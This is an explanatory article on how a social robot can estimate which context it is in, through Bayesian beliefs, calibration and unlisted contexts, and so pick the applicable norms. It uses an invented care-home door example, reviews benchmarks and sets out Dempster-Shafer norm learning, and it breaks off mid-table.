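# Choosing which norms apply when a robot is uncertain about its context

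## Why a robot needs different norms in different contexts

A social norm is a rule of conduct that most members of a community follow and expect one another to follow. Most norms apply only in some situations. *Normativity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of hitting a person, which is acceptable in a boxing match but not in daily life. A robot that fetches medicine, tidies rooms or checks on people in a care home encounters many situations in a day and has to follow the norms that apply in each. Its cameras and microphones often don't provide enough information to determine which situation it is in.

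*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino et al., 2023) lists eight principles for robots that move around people. Seven are aims such as safety, comfort and politeness. The eighth, contextual appropriateness, determines how much each of the others should weigh at a given moment. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital robot is bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, so politeness matters less than getting there. That robot knows its task, but a robot that comes across someone lying down, with no instructions about them, has to work out for itself whether to prioritize politeness.

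### Norms, contexts and beliefs

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, if enough people in the community follow it and demand that others do too. This demand separates a norm from a widespread habit. For example, people insist that others queue for coffee, but not that they add milk to it, even though many people do.

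Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, write a norm in logical form:

C₁, …, Cₙ ⇒ D(A)

Each C is a condition that holds in the world, A is an action or a state, and D is one of three deontic operators, which express duty or permission: O for obligatory, F for forbidden and P for permitted. If the robot is in a library, being quiet is obligatory, yelling is forbidden and reading is permitted. Every obligatory action is also permitted, but a permitted action may be optional. The robot has a duty not to perform a forbidden action. Sarathy and colleagues also give each norm an uncertainty interval, which is a lower and an upper bound on the support for it. The interval matters when a robot has to learn its norms from evidence.

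Three operators give only a coarse scale of norm strength. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four studies in which people agreed on finer grades, with "frowned upon" weaker than "unacceptable" and "unacceptable" weaker than "forbidden". Prescriptions are graded too. A robot with a single kind of prohibition cannot distinguish a breach that draws mild disapproval from one that frightens somebody. The numerical losses introduced later allow it to make that distinction.

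*The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) points out that "context" in this research can mean the circumstances of one encounter or a whole field of application, such as healthcare. Here it means the kind of situation the robot is in, as defined by the place, the activity and the people present, insofar as these determine which norms apply. The 2019 analysis by Malle and colleagues adds the time of day and the agent's own role. A restaurant is one context for a waiter and another for a customer, so a robot can't identify its context from the room alone.

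All the norms that apply in one context make up its norm set. A robot that knows its context can look up the norm set and act on it. A robot that does not know needs a belief over contexts: a probability b(c) for each context c it might be in, with

Σ b(c) = 1.

Certainty is the special case in which one context has probability 1. The equation assumes that the list of contexts is complete and that only one context holds at a time. Neither is guaranteed. For example, an emergency can happen in a bedroom, so whoever writes the list has to decide whether that counts as "bedroom" or "emergency".

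A robot could also do without contexts. Malle and colleagues describe two designs and leave open which is right. In one, the robot gathers features of its surroundings until some context becomes likely, then activates that context's norm set. In the other, it links norms directly to features (a chair, someone else's phone, a person giving a speech) and never names the context, relying on the right features occurring together. The second design is simpler and may be all a robot needs when the features agree, but it does worse when they disagree. Suppose a bed activates the norm to knock and a motionless body activates the norm to go in. Unlike a robot with a belief over contexts, this robot cannot represent that only one of the two norms applies, depending on a fact it has yet to establish.

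### What people do when they see a scene

Grouping norms by context makes sense only if norms differ from one context to the next. The main evidence that they do comes from two experiments with photographs.

Yoed Kenett and colleagues presented the first, a generation study, as a conference poster in 2016, and Sarathy and colleagues report its results. One hundred people recruited online each saw pictures of four out of eight everyday scenes, including a library, a jogging path, a restaurant and a boardroom. For each picture, they had 60 seconds to type whatever actions came to mind. Some participants listed actions that are allowed there, some listed actions that are not allowed, and others listed actions that one is supposed to do. Their answers agreed strongly even though they could type anything. Of those listing permissions, 84% wrote "reading" for the library and 87% wrote "running"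 for the jogging path. The researchers then took the seven most frequent permitted actions for each scene, 56 in all, and found that only 5 appeared in more than one scene.

That figure probably overstates how much norms differ. People asked to list what they may do in a library name the activities libraries are for and leave out others that may also be fine there, such as sitting on the floor or checking the time. A second experiment, the detection study, avoids this problem by supplying the actions. In it, 360 people saw the same pictures and judged 14 actions for each, one at a time. Seven were from the list earlier participants had produced for that scene, and seven were from the lists for other scenes. The participants who judged permissions accepted 97.2% of the scene's own actions and 66.1% of those from other scenes.

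Moving a popular action to a different scene changed it from allowed to not allowed about a third of the time. A robot that mistakes its context will therefore often still behave acceptably, but how often depends on the place. On the jogging path, participants accepted 75% of the actions taken from other scenes. In the library they accepted only 43%, so they rejected such actions more than twice as often there.

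These percentages concern permissions only. *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller account of the same line of research and finds that prohibitions are less specific to a scene. Among the ten most frequent norms of each type for each scene, 87.5% of prescriptions belonged to a single scene, compared with 48.8% of prohibitions. The recognition task also suggested this difference.

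| Type of norm | Accepted for the scene's own actions | Accepted for actions from other scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription | 95% | 51% |
| Permission | 98% | 65% |
| Prohibition | 83% | 68% |

Malle and colleagues suggest that a scene reminds people what to do there, but that they think of a prohibition only when they consider the forbidden act. People arriving at a beach, for example, do not think about the ban on murder. If this pattern holds more widely, a robot unsure of its context should rely more on its prohibitions than on its duties, since more of the prohibitions will still apply if it has misjudged where it is. Dangerous places may be an exception, because Malle and colleagues expect them to evoke more prohibitions, and more specific ones.

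The researchers chose photographs in which the context was clear, so the experiments cannot show how people cope when it is unclear. They used only public places, because they thought these were most likely to evoke shared norms, and picked scenes that were familiar, distinct from one another and easy to capture in a picture. None of the eight scenes was an emergency. In the listing task described in the 2021 report, a sentence before each picture told viewers what role to imagine ("You are a farm worker"). Participants never had to work out where they were, and they could not wait for a second clue, call out or take another look. The experiments show that norms change with the context once people know what the context is. How people work that out is "currently unknown", according to Malle and colleagues.

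### Three kinds of doubt

A robot may be unsure how to act for different reasons. It may not know which context it is in. It may know the context but not the norms. For example, it may be sure that it is outside a resident's bedroom but not know whether this home expects staff to wait for an answer or to knock and walk in. Or it may know both and find that the norms conflict, say because the resident has asked for quiet until nine and the nurse has ordered a tablet at eight. Every available action then breaks at least one norm. In 2019, Malle and colleagues proposed comparing how strongly the community demands each norm in such cases.

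The remedies also differ. A robot can find out what kind of room it is facing by looking through the door again, but to learn the customs of the house it has to watch the staff or ask them. Looking also can't settle whether a resident's wish outranks a nurse's order. From here on, the main subject is uncertainty about the context, and uncertainty about the norms is covered where the two interact.

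Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies on 150 everyday norms and found that the norms differed between societies and had changed over twenty years. Individuals also differ systematically in which robot actions they find appropriate, and *StARS* (2026) warns that models trained on averaged ratings hide this disagreement.

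Where an average is good enough, though, language models can already predict people's judgments well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations, such as crying on a bus or reading in church, and had 555 Americans rate how appropriate the combinations were. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average ratings than any single participant's own ratings were. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the researchers asked it to estimate the average but asked participants only for their own view. More importantly, the researchers described each situation to the model in words, so it never had to work out the context itself.

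Performance drops when a model has to find the context in a picture. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) placed three AI models in simulated scenes where the obvious way to finish an errand breaks an unstated norm. In one errand, the agent is visiting a friend's house and has to find a ball, which is in somebody's bedroom behind an open door. The models respected the privacy of the bedroom in 0.7% of trials, and in 71.3% when the instruction included the rule against entering bedrooms without permission.

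Those two figures alone do not show whether the models lacked the norm or failed to see that it applied. A further comparison, using Gemini 3 Pro on all 550 scenes, helps separate these explanations. The model complied in 21.6% of scenes with no help, 24.5% when given five general norms retrieved from a large database, and 67.1% when given a short description of the relevant facts in the scene, with no rule attached. Its main difficulty, then, was identifying the facts that make a norm apply. The size of the gap is questionable, however, because Zhao and colleagues did not check whether the retrieved norms were relevant, and their description for the bedroom errand included an instruction to consider whether to enter, which partly states the rule.

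Newer models follow norms well when given them. In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models as controllers of a simulated household robot. In 11 episodes, they reversed the house rules so that, for example, children were to get their food before their elders. Models that had passed under the original rule also passed under the reversed one in 56 of 57 cases. But Kim and colleagues designed every episode to have one appropriate outcome, so we can infer little from their results about a robot whose evidence fits two contexts that call for opposite actions.

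Doubt about the context is also hard to separate from doubt about the norms and from conflict between norms. Suppose a robot watches a nurse enter what looks like a bedroom without knocking. Nurses in this home may not need to knock, the room may not be a bedroom, or something may be wrong inside. What the robot should learn about the norm depends on what it believes about the context. Doubt about the context can also look like a conflict between norms. "Go in at once" and "do not go in" seem to set rescue against privacy, but they belong to different norm sets, and only one of those sets is in force. A robot that treated this as a true conflict and ranked rescue above privacy would enter the room of every resident who lay down for a nap.

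### A half-open door in a care home

One invented case makes it possible to compare methods on the same problem. Its numbers are also invented and are not evidence about real care homes. A nursing home is a sensible setting for a first attempt because, according to Malle and colleagues, a robot there would encounter a limited number of contexts.

A care-home robot passes a half-open door and sees a person lying down inside. The room might be a common room where someone is resting on a sofa, in which case the robot is allowed to enter. It might be a private bedroom, where the robot must knock and wait for an answer. Or there might be an emergency because the person has collapsed, in which case the robot must enter at once. The three contexts don't overlap, because "emergency" covers a collapse in any room and the other two apply only when nothing is wrong. The robot can enter, knock and wait,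 or call out from the doorway.

| Context | Enter | Knock and wait | Call out from the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common room | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Private bedroom | Forbidden until someone answers | Obligatory | Falls short of the duty to knock and wait |
| Emergency | Obligatory, at once | Breaks the duty to enter at once | Breaks the duty to enter at once |

The bedroom norm has some legal backing. HHS's *State Operations Manual Appendix PP* (2025), the US health department's guidance for inspectors of long-term care homes, treats a lack of visual privacy as a deficiency when a resident is receiving treatment or personal care in a bedroom. A robot that barges in at such a moment could therefore cause a deficiency, as well as being rude.

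No action in the table satisfies all three norm sets. Entering is right in two of the contexts but an intrusion in the third. Knocking and waiting is right in the bedroom and harmless in the common room, but it delays help for a person who has collapsed. A robot that knew its context would never need to call out, because another action always works at least as well. Calling out may still be worth considering if the robot is unsure of its context, depending on how probable each context is and how much harm each mistake would do.

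## How a robot estimates which context it is in

At the half-open door, the robot has a camera image of someone lying down and needs a probability for each of the three contexts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gets it from one to the other. The rule takes a prior p(c), which is how probable context c was before the robot looked, and a likelihood P(e | c), which is how often the robot would get evidence e in context c. The belief is then

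b(c) = P(e | c) · p(c) / Σ P(e | c′) · p(c′)

The sum runs over all the contexts on the list, so the beliefs add up to one.

Suppose that 75% of the half-open doors in this home lead to a common room where nothing is wrong, 24% to a bedroom where nothing is wrong, and 1% to an emergency. The robot would see a person lying down in 11% of the common rooms, 25% of the bedrooms and 75% of the emergencies. (In the other emergencies the person has slumped in a chair, say, or fallen out of sight.)

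| Context | Prior | Probability of seeing a person lying down | Product | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common room | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.0825 | 0.55 |
| Private bedroom | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.0600 | 0.40 |
| Emergency | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.0075 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.15, and dividing each by 0.15 gives the belief. In terms of counts, the robot would see someone lying down behind 1,500 of 10,000 doors: 825 in common rooms, 600 in bedrooms and 75 in emergencies. Seeing someone lying down raises the probability of an emergency fivefold, but only to 1 in 20, because emergencies are rare.

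The answer depends heavily on the prior, and few care homes could say whether 1% or 2% of their doors lead to emergencies. If the figure were 2% instead of 1%, with correspondingly fewer doors leading to common rooms, the estimated probability of an emergency would be almost 10%.

A prior of zero is worse than an inaccurate prior above zero, because no evidence can raise it. *Place Categorization and Semantic Mapping on a Mobile Robot* (Sünderhauf, Dayoub and colleagues, 2015) used an image classifier with 205 place categories on a university campus, and set the prior of all but 13 to zero because the robot could not encounter the others there. This is a sensible way to keep a robot from mistaking a corridor for a place that isn't on campus. But if a designer set the prior of a rare but dangerous context to zero, the robot could never recognize it.

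An image classifier outputs the probability of each context given the image, rather than the likelihood. That probability already includes a prior, which is each context's share of the training images. A classifier trained on equal numbers of common rooms, bedrooms and emergencies would give an emergency at this door a probability of 68%, because 0.75 / (0.11 + 0.25 + 0.75) ≈ 0.68. A robot that relied on this figure would often burst in on people who were napping. To get back to 5%, the designer has to divide out the training shares and multiply by the shares in the robot's actual setting.

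### Updating the belief over time

A robot sees a stream of images, and the belief after one image can serve as the prior for the next. The full method, a Bayes filter, has two steps. First the robot allows for the chance that the context has changed since the last image:

b⁻(c) = Σ P(c now | c′ before) · b(c′)

The robot then multiplies b⁻(c) by the likelihood of the new image and rescales, as before. The filter that Sünderhauf and colleagues describe skips the first step and multiplies each new classifier output by the previous belief. On an indoor recording, it smoothed out isolated misclassifications that appeared when the robot classified each image separately.

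Multiplying like this assumes that each image adds new evidence, but a second image taken at the half-open door a moment later shows the same scene. If the robot counts "person lying down" again, its belief in an emergency rises from 5% to 19%. A third image raises it to 47%, and a tenth to over 99.9%, although the robot has learned nothing new. The campus robot's classifier took about 30 milliseconds per image, so within a third of a second the robot could become almost certain that a napping person had collapsed. The example therefore counts the sight of the person once. New evidence would be something that the first image did not already contain and that is more likely in some of the three contexts than in others, such as the person turning over.

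The opposite fault is a belief so firm that later evidence can't change it. Sünderhauf and colleagues' map stores a probability for each kind of place in each cell of the floor plan. They put upper and lower limits on how far the evidence could accumulate, so that later images could still correct a mistake.

A simpler way to steady a classifier's fluctuating output is to average its last few predictions, but this delays the robot's response to real changes. For example, a robot might make two predictions a second and average the last ten. If a resting resident collapses and the classifier's output for "emergency" jumps from 0.05 to 0.90, the average will not pass 0.50 until the sixth new prediction, three seconds later. Doubling the window would nearly double the wait. A robot that reacted once the average passed 0.20 would need only one second. How much the delay matters therefore depends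 on how the robot uses its belief as well as on the smoothing.

### Whether the probabilities mean what they say

The discussion so far assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. Any set of scores can be rescaled to lie between zero and one and add up to one. To be useful in a decision, the scores also need to be calibrated. For example, when the classifier gives a context a probability of 80%, that context should be the correct one about 80% of the time.

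Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the image classifiers of the time fell well short. They sorted predictions into M bins by confidence, compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions, and averaged the gaps:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m and n is the total number of predictions. On a standard test with 100 image categories, this expected calibration error was 4.85% for an old five-layer network and 16.53% for a 110-layer network. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence scores were far too high.

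Temperature scaling, the remedy that worked best on images, divides the network's raw scores by a single number T before turning them into probabilities. T is chosen using labelled examples kept out of training, and a T above 1 flattens the probabilities. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the calibration error to 1.26%.

Temperature scaling never changes which context is most likely, so it doesn't affect a robot that acts on the likeliest context alone. It does matter to a method that also uses the smaller probabilities, as the care-home example shows. If an overconfident classifier squares the correct probabilities and rescales them, which is the distortion that T = 2 would undo, then 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 become 0.65, 0.34 and 0.005. The largest probability rises by only ten points, but the probability of an emergency falls from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 190, which is too low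 by a factor of nine.

The standard error measure could easily fail to reflect this, because Guo and colleagues compute it from only the top prediction, which is almost never "emergency". Someone would have to check the emergency probabilities separately, and that requires data from many doors. A robot passing 100 half-open doors a day would need more than three months to collect 75 emergencies with a person lying down, even in a home as accident-prone as the invented one.

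Calibration in one setting also doesn't carry over reliably to another. Guo and colleagues assume that the examples used to choose T resemble those the network will later receive. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier tests in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when conditions differed from training. A value of T chosen in one home by daylight may be wrong in another home, or in the same home at night.

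A robot's probabilities need to differ between doors as well as be well calibrated. If 1% of doors had an emergency behind them, a robot that ignored its camera and reported 1% at every door would be perfectly calibrated, but its reports would be useless for identifying emergencies. Some measures assess both qualities, including the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 if there was an emergency and 0 if not).

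### A full pipeline from 2021

*A Deep Learning Approach To Multi-Context Socially-Aware Navigation* (Banisetty, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system that turned sensor data into context-dependent behaviour on a wheeled Pioneer robot. Most earlier planners for moving politely among people handled one situation, such as passing somebody in a hallway. This system handled several, so it first had to recognize which one it was in.

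The system used two classifiers. The first, a neural network, sorted camera images into four contexts: art gallery, hallway, vending machine and "other". The team collected 4,773 pictures from the internet, using kitchens, living rooms and dining rooms for "other". The second classifier handled contexts that depend on how people stand rather than on the room. A laser scanner located people by their legs, and the system computed how closely their positions matched a circle (1 for a perfect circle, close to 0 for a line) and how closely they matched a straight line. It used these two numbers to decide whether the people were a conversation group or a queue.

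On video the image network's predictions flickered, so the team averaged the recent ones. The system then selected a set of objectives that the researchers had picked by hand for each context:

| Context | Social objectives |
|---|---|
| Art gallery | Keep out of people's personal space and out of the space between a viewer and the artwork |
| Hallway | Keep out of personal space and stay on the right |
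| Conversation group | Respect each person's space and the space they share, and join at a suitable spot on the circle |
| Queue | Respect personal space and join at the end |

A path planner scored possible movements on these objectives, as well as on reaching the goal and avoiding collisions. In the "other" context, it defaulted to ordinary, non-social navigation.

The image classifier reached 94.33% accuracy on validation data, which came from the same internet collection as its training pictures. It did at least as well on 60 pictures taken around the University of Nevada campus, making two mistakes and correctly classifying 93% of art galleries, 100% of hallways and 92% of vending machines. But the campus test left out the "other" class because it was only a placeholder, so every picture showed one of the three named contexts. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the robot would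 mistake an unfamiliar place for one of them. The internet test set offers some evidence, since the network assigned 8 of 100 "other" pictures to a named context, even though they showed the same kinds of room as the "other" pictures in training. The queue classifier made no errors, but it had only 341 samples in total, some of them simulated, and it had to label people as either a queue or a group even when they formed neither.

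The network produces a probability for each context. The system then applies the most-probable-context rule, which means it acts on the norms of the likeliest context and ignores the others. At the half-open door, it would select "common room", which has a probability of 55%, and the robot would enter without taking the remaining 45% into account.

In *Towards a Unified Planner For Socially-Aware Navigation*, an earlier paper from the same laboratory, Banisetty and Feil-Seifer (2018) proposed using the context probabilities either to select the objectives or to weight them. The 2021 system used the probabilities to select the objectives.

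Briefly misclassifying the context may do little harm in navigation. When a conversation group turned into a queue in front of the robot, the classification wavered for a moment, and Banisetty and colleagues argue that a fraction of a second of error should not affect the robot's overall social performance. A robot can correct a brief drift towards the wrong side of a hallway, but it can't undo opening a bedroom door, so the argument does not carry over to actions that take effect at once.

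### Contexts that are not on the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed contexts, even if the true one is not listed. If the room behind the door is an unlisted treatment room with a patient inside, the robot still computes 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. It cannot tell from those numbers that the true context is missing.

A catch-all class is one answer, but its training examples can only come from places somebody thought of. Another is to measure how far the new scene lies from everything the robot has seen. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, tried this on Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot. Pepper turned its head to film a location, and a neural network converted each image into a long list of numbers. For each known category the system stored the averages of clusters of similar images. If a new scene was too far from all of these averages, Pepper announced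 an unknown category and asked the experimenter to name it. (It then asked which actions were permitted there, which is a way of learning norms.)

The researchers drove Pepper to 10 locations at Penn State in five categories: bathroom, classroom, library, office and kitchen. Five locations were the first of their category, and the other five belonged to a category Pepper already knew. Pepper was right about 80% of each group, or four out of five locations. This figure is very uncertain because there were so few trials. A robot with an even chance of being right each time would get at least four out of five right in almost 20% of runs.

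The two bathrooms looked drastically different, so a strict distance threshold would make the robot treat the second as a new context. A looser threshold might make it mistake a treatment room for a bedroom. Appearance is also the wrong test for some new contexts. When a doctor starts examining somebody in a common room, the norms change but the room looks much the same. Pepper also needed about 47 seconds at each location, which is acceptable on a campus tour but far too long when someone has collapsed.

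Adding a new context to the robot's list can be quick once a person has named it. Sünderhauf and colleagues taught their system to recognize doors, which were missing from its 205 categories, by training a small extra classifier on 80 pictures of elevator doors and 26,000 pictures of other things. Training took 57 seconds. When the robot was driven through an office, it found 8 of 10 doors and mistook two other things for doors, including a wooden plank on a wall. Collecting the 80 pictures may be the difficult part for a rare context, such as a person collapsing in a care home, because few homes will have photographs of 80 collapses.

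### Contexts inside contexts, and the borders between them

The campus maps show that buildings rarely fit the assumption that only one context holds at a time. All nine environments that Sünderhauf and colleagues mapped turned out to be mixtures. The office contained a corridor and a kitchen area. Part of the supermarket was labeled a clothing store, and the researchers confirmed that this part sold clothes. Image-by-image accuracy ranged from 100% in the corridor to 49% in a lobby and 33% outdoors, with a weighted average of 68%. Some of those errors may come more from giving a mixed place a single label than from poor vision.

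A designer can handle nested contexts by defining them so that they can't overlap, as in the care-home example, or by having the robot keep separate beliefs about the place, the activity and the people, and combine them. The second approach is more flexible, but ten kinds of place, five activities and three groups of people already make 150 contexts, each of which needs norms. The beliefs also aren't independent. People lie down more often in bedrooms than in common rooms, so a robot that estimated the probabilities of place and activity separately and multiplied them would get the probabilities of the combinations wrong.

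The same entanglement can lead a robot to count evidence twice. Sünderhauf and colleagues had a robot use its recognition that it was in a kitchen to help identify objects, since a mug is likelier there than a motorbike. The share of objects it identified correctly rose from 0% to 54%. If the robot then took the mugs as further evidence that it was in a kitchen, it would be using its belief about the place to support that same belief.

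Borders between contexts cause a different problem, because a camera records what is in front of the robot, while many norms depend on where the robot is or is about to go. In the food court, the label changed with the direction the robot faced. It was "restaurant" towards the tables, "food court" towards the stalls and, wrongly, "lobby" in the areas in between. Large windows in the supermarket led the system to label parts of it "botanical garden" and "parking lot". A robot at a half-open door stands in a corridor but looks into a room. The corridor's norms permit it to stand there, but the room's norms govern entering. It makes more sense to base the context on where the action will happen than on where the robot stands, and the example does so.

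### What vision-language models change

Vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text, don't have to be trained to choose from a fixed list of contexts, whether the list has four entries or 205. They can describe a treatment room without having a category for it, but they may not pick out the facts that determine which norms apply.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on NormAct, a benchmark of 550 simulated errands, without giving them any hint about norms. The models achieved the errand's goal in 67.4% of trials and complied with the unstated norm in 24.7%. The most common outcome, in 779 of 1,650 trials, was that the model completed the errand but broke the norm.

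Gemini 3 Pro's results with different hints suggested that the main difficulty was reading the scene, but two further results complicate this. Naming a broad category of norm, such as traffic rules, describes nothing in the picture, yet it raised the three models' compliance from 24.7% to 43.9%, so part of the problem seems to be that the models were not checking for a norm at all. Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model to write a hint from the image and the errand, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's compliance from 21.6% to 50.2%. When they withheld the image from the small model, compliance reached only 36.7%, so the picture clearly mattered, but a hint based on the errand alone still helped.

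LUDIUS, the household benchmark of Kim and colleagues, gives models the rules, and models that passed an episode almost always passed it again with the rule reversed. This fits the idea that the difficulty lies much more in noticing that a norm applies than in obeying it. Supplying the rule did not guarantee success, though. Seven models each attempted 11 episodes under the original rules, and 57 of the 77 attempts succeeded. Across all 100 episodes about household norms, GPT-4o, the oldest model, passed 37%, and the other six passed between 77% and 87%.

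The two benchmarks differ in too many other ways for this contrast to be conclusive. Apart from GPT-4o, the models tested in LUDIUS were newer, and included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The LUDIUS robot gets a panoramic view with boxes drawn around recognized faces and a record of earlier conversations, and residents react to what it does. In NormAct, the model gets a first-person view and plans the whole errand at once. When Zhao and colleagues stated the exact rule, compliance rose only to 63.8%, still below what the newer models achieved in LUDIUS, so whether a model has the rule can't explain the whole gap.

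Some evidence seems to point the other way. In *EGONORMIA*, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed models short first-person videos and asked them to choose the most appropriate of five next actions and the reason for it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right in 53.7% of cases, compared with 92.4% for people. The researchers attributed more than 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and fewer than 25% to perception.

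This is less of a contradiction than it looks, for two reasons. First, EgoNormia deliberately favours scenes where norms conflict, so a model that perceives a scene correctly must still resolve the conflict, which is the harder part. Second, Rezaei and colleagues count misreading the situation as a failure of reasoning. In one of their examples, Gemini mistakes a scene for a leg-press exercise and offers to support the lift. In the terms used for the care home, that mistake about the context is an error in the belief, even if it is classed as a reasoning failure.

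These benchmarks score what a model does, but a belief over contexts also requires a measure of the model's confidence. The obvious way to get one is to prompt the model for a number. *VL-Calibration*, a 2026 training method, addresses the concern that a model's expectations from language can mask its uncertainty about the image. It trains the model to give one confidence score for its perception of the image and another for its reasoning. The method combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, so 90% confidence in reasoning and 30% in perception give 45%, compared with an ordinary average of 60%.

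Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on what it saw. They replaced the model's written description of an image with a substantially different one and checked whether the stated confidence changed. In the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B, it hardly changed in about 40% of cases. After VL-Calibration training, it hardly changed in 82% to 90%. Confidence also did not reliably fall after the model had written "wait" or "let me recheck". Yet a larger version of the trained model had a low calibration error of 0.081. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can achieve this by learning how often it is right at each level of difficulty, without examining the case in hand. The robot that reports 1% at every door does a simpler version of the same thing. The study tested only small models, mainly on mathematical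 and diagram problems, and the largest models may do better.

For models that control a robot directly, the available confidence estimates whether the robot will succeed at its task, not which context it is in. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied models that turn images and instructions into motor commands. They averaged the probabilities the model gave to its chosen commands and treated the result as its estimate that the task would succeed. In simulation, averaging this estimate over several rewordings of the same instruction consistently reduced the calibration error. However, a robot could have a well-calibrated 95% confidence that it will reach a bed and still have no estimate of whether it is allowed to enter the room.

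Models are also poor at recognizing when the evidence doesn't settle a question. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 questions that a robot could not properly answer from what it had seen. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, abstained on 42.79% of them, compared with 91.17% for people. Its rate depended on why the question couldn't be answered. It abstained 86% of the time when the information was simply missing, such as who had put a vase on the table, but only 4% of the time when the question fitted several things in view, such as "the white cabinet" in a room with more than one. A half-open door that could lead to a common room or a bedroom is more like the cabinet case, because what the robot sees fits more than one answer.

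## Learning norms when the context is in doubt

The robot at the half-open door knows what each context requires and is unsure only which context it is in. A robot that is new to a care home must also learn the norms, often by watching people, and must decide which context each observation belongs to. If it mistakes a bedroom for a common room, it will use what it sees there to draw conclusions about the norms for common rooms.

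Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, built a learner for this situation. It attaches an uncertainty interval to each norm:

[α, β] :: C ⇒ D(A)

C, D and A are the context, deontic operator and action, as before, and α and β are the interval's lower and upper bounds.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

The intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for reasoning from evidence that Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book. Shafer illustrates it with a friend, Betty, whom he considers reliable with probability 0.9. Betty tells him that a limb has fallen on his car. This must be true if she is reliable, but it may also be true if she isn't. Her word therefore justifies a belief of 0.9 that a limb fell. It justifies a belief of zero, not 0.1, that no limb fell, according to the continuation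 of the example quoted in *Intensional Cyberforensics* (2013). The remaining 0.1 supports neither answer.

The theory starts from a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. A mass function m divides a total of one among sets of answers, so evidence that fits several answers can go to all of them jointly. Two quantities follow for any set of answers A:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B), summed over every set B contained in A

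Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A)

Belief, Bel, is the evidence that supports A. Plausibility, Pl, is all the evidence that does not contradict A. Together they form the interval [Bel, Pl], which is [0.9, 1] for Betty's fallen limb.

Sarathy and colleagues give some invented norms for a library. One, that being quiet is obligatory, has the interval [0.9, 1], meaning that 0.9 of the evidence supports it, none contradicts it and 0.1 is uncommitted. Another, that talking is forbidden, has the interval [0.3, 0.6], meaning that 0.3 of the evidence supports it, 0.4 contradicts it and 0.3 is uncommitted.

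The centre of the interval is the best estimate, and a wider interval means less evidence. Centre and width are easy to confuse. Sarathy and colleagues call the interval for the ban on talking wide and the interval for a duty to talk, [0, 0.3], narrow, but both are 0.3 wide and differ only in their centres.

### How the learner updates a norm

The learner begins with [0, 1], which means complete ignorance, and revises both bounds after each observation d:

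Bel_new(N) = p₁ · Bel_old(N) + p₂ · Bel(N | d)

Pl_new(N) = p₁ · Pl_old(N) + p₂ · Pl(N | d)

The weights p₁, for old evidence, and p₂, for new evidence, add up to 1. If the observation clearly supports norm N, then Bel(N | d) and Pl(N | d) are both 1. If it clearly contradicts N, both are 0. If it contains no information about N, Bel(N | d) is 0 and Pl(N | d) is 1.

Suppose p₁ is 0.9, p₂ is 0.1 and the norm is that talking is permitted. After one person endorses it, the interval goes from [0, 1] to [0.1, 1]. After a second person rejects it, the interval becomes [0.09, 0.9]. After a third person gives no answer, it widens slightly to [0.081, 0.91].

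Each clear yes or no multiplies the width by p₁, whether or not it agrees with earlier answers, so the width after n such answers is p₁ⁿ. Disagreement among people therefore moves the centre without affecting the width.

For less clear observations, the learner uses a formula from Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*:

Bel(N | d) = Bel(N and d) / [Bel(N and d) + Pl(d without N)]

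Fagin and Halpern proposed their formula because Dempster's can give a more precise answer than the evidence supports. In their example, a jailer will execute two of three prisoners, a, b and c, and pardon one at random. Prisoner a asks for the name of another prisoner who will die, and the jailer truthfully names b. If a is pardoned, the jailer could have named either b or c, and nobody knows which he would prefer. Prisoner a's chance of survival could be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, depending on that preference. Fagin and Halpern's formula gives this whole range, but Dempster's gives exactly 1/2, which is right only if the jailer always names b when he can.

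### Two agents walk from a library to a boardroom

In the simulation by Sarathy and colleagues, two agents move from the general area of a library into a boardroom, learning which actions are permitted in each. Their observations are answers from the detection study described earlier, in which people judged from photographs whether actions were permitted. One agent always knows where it is. The other is unsure only around the threshold, so it counts what it observes there towards the norms of both contexts.

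The researchers chose six actions. Four had data for both the library and the boardroom, one had data only for the library, and one had data only for the boardroom. The human figure in the table is the share of participants who said the action was permitted.

| Action and context | Human figure | Sure agent | Unsure agent |
|---|---|---|---|
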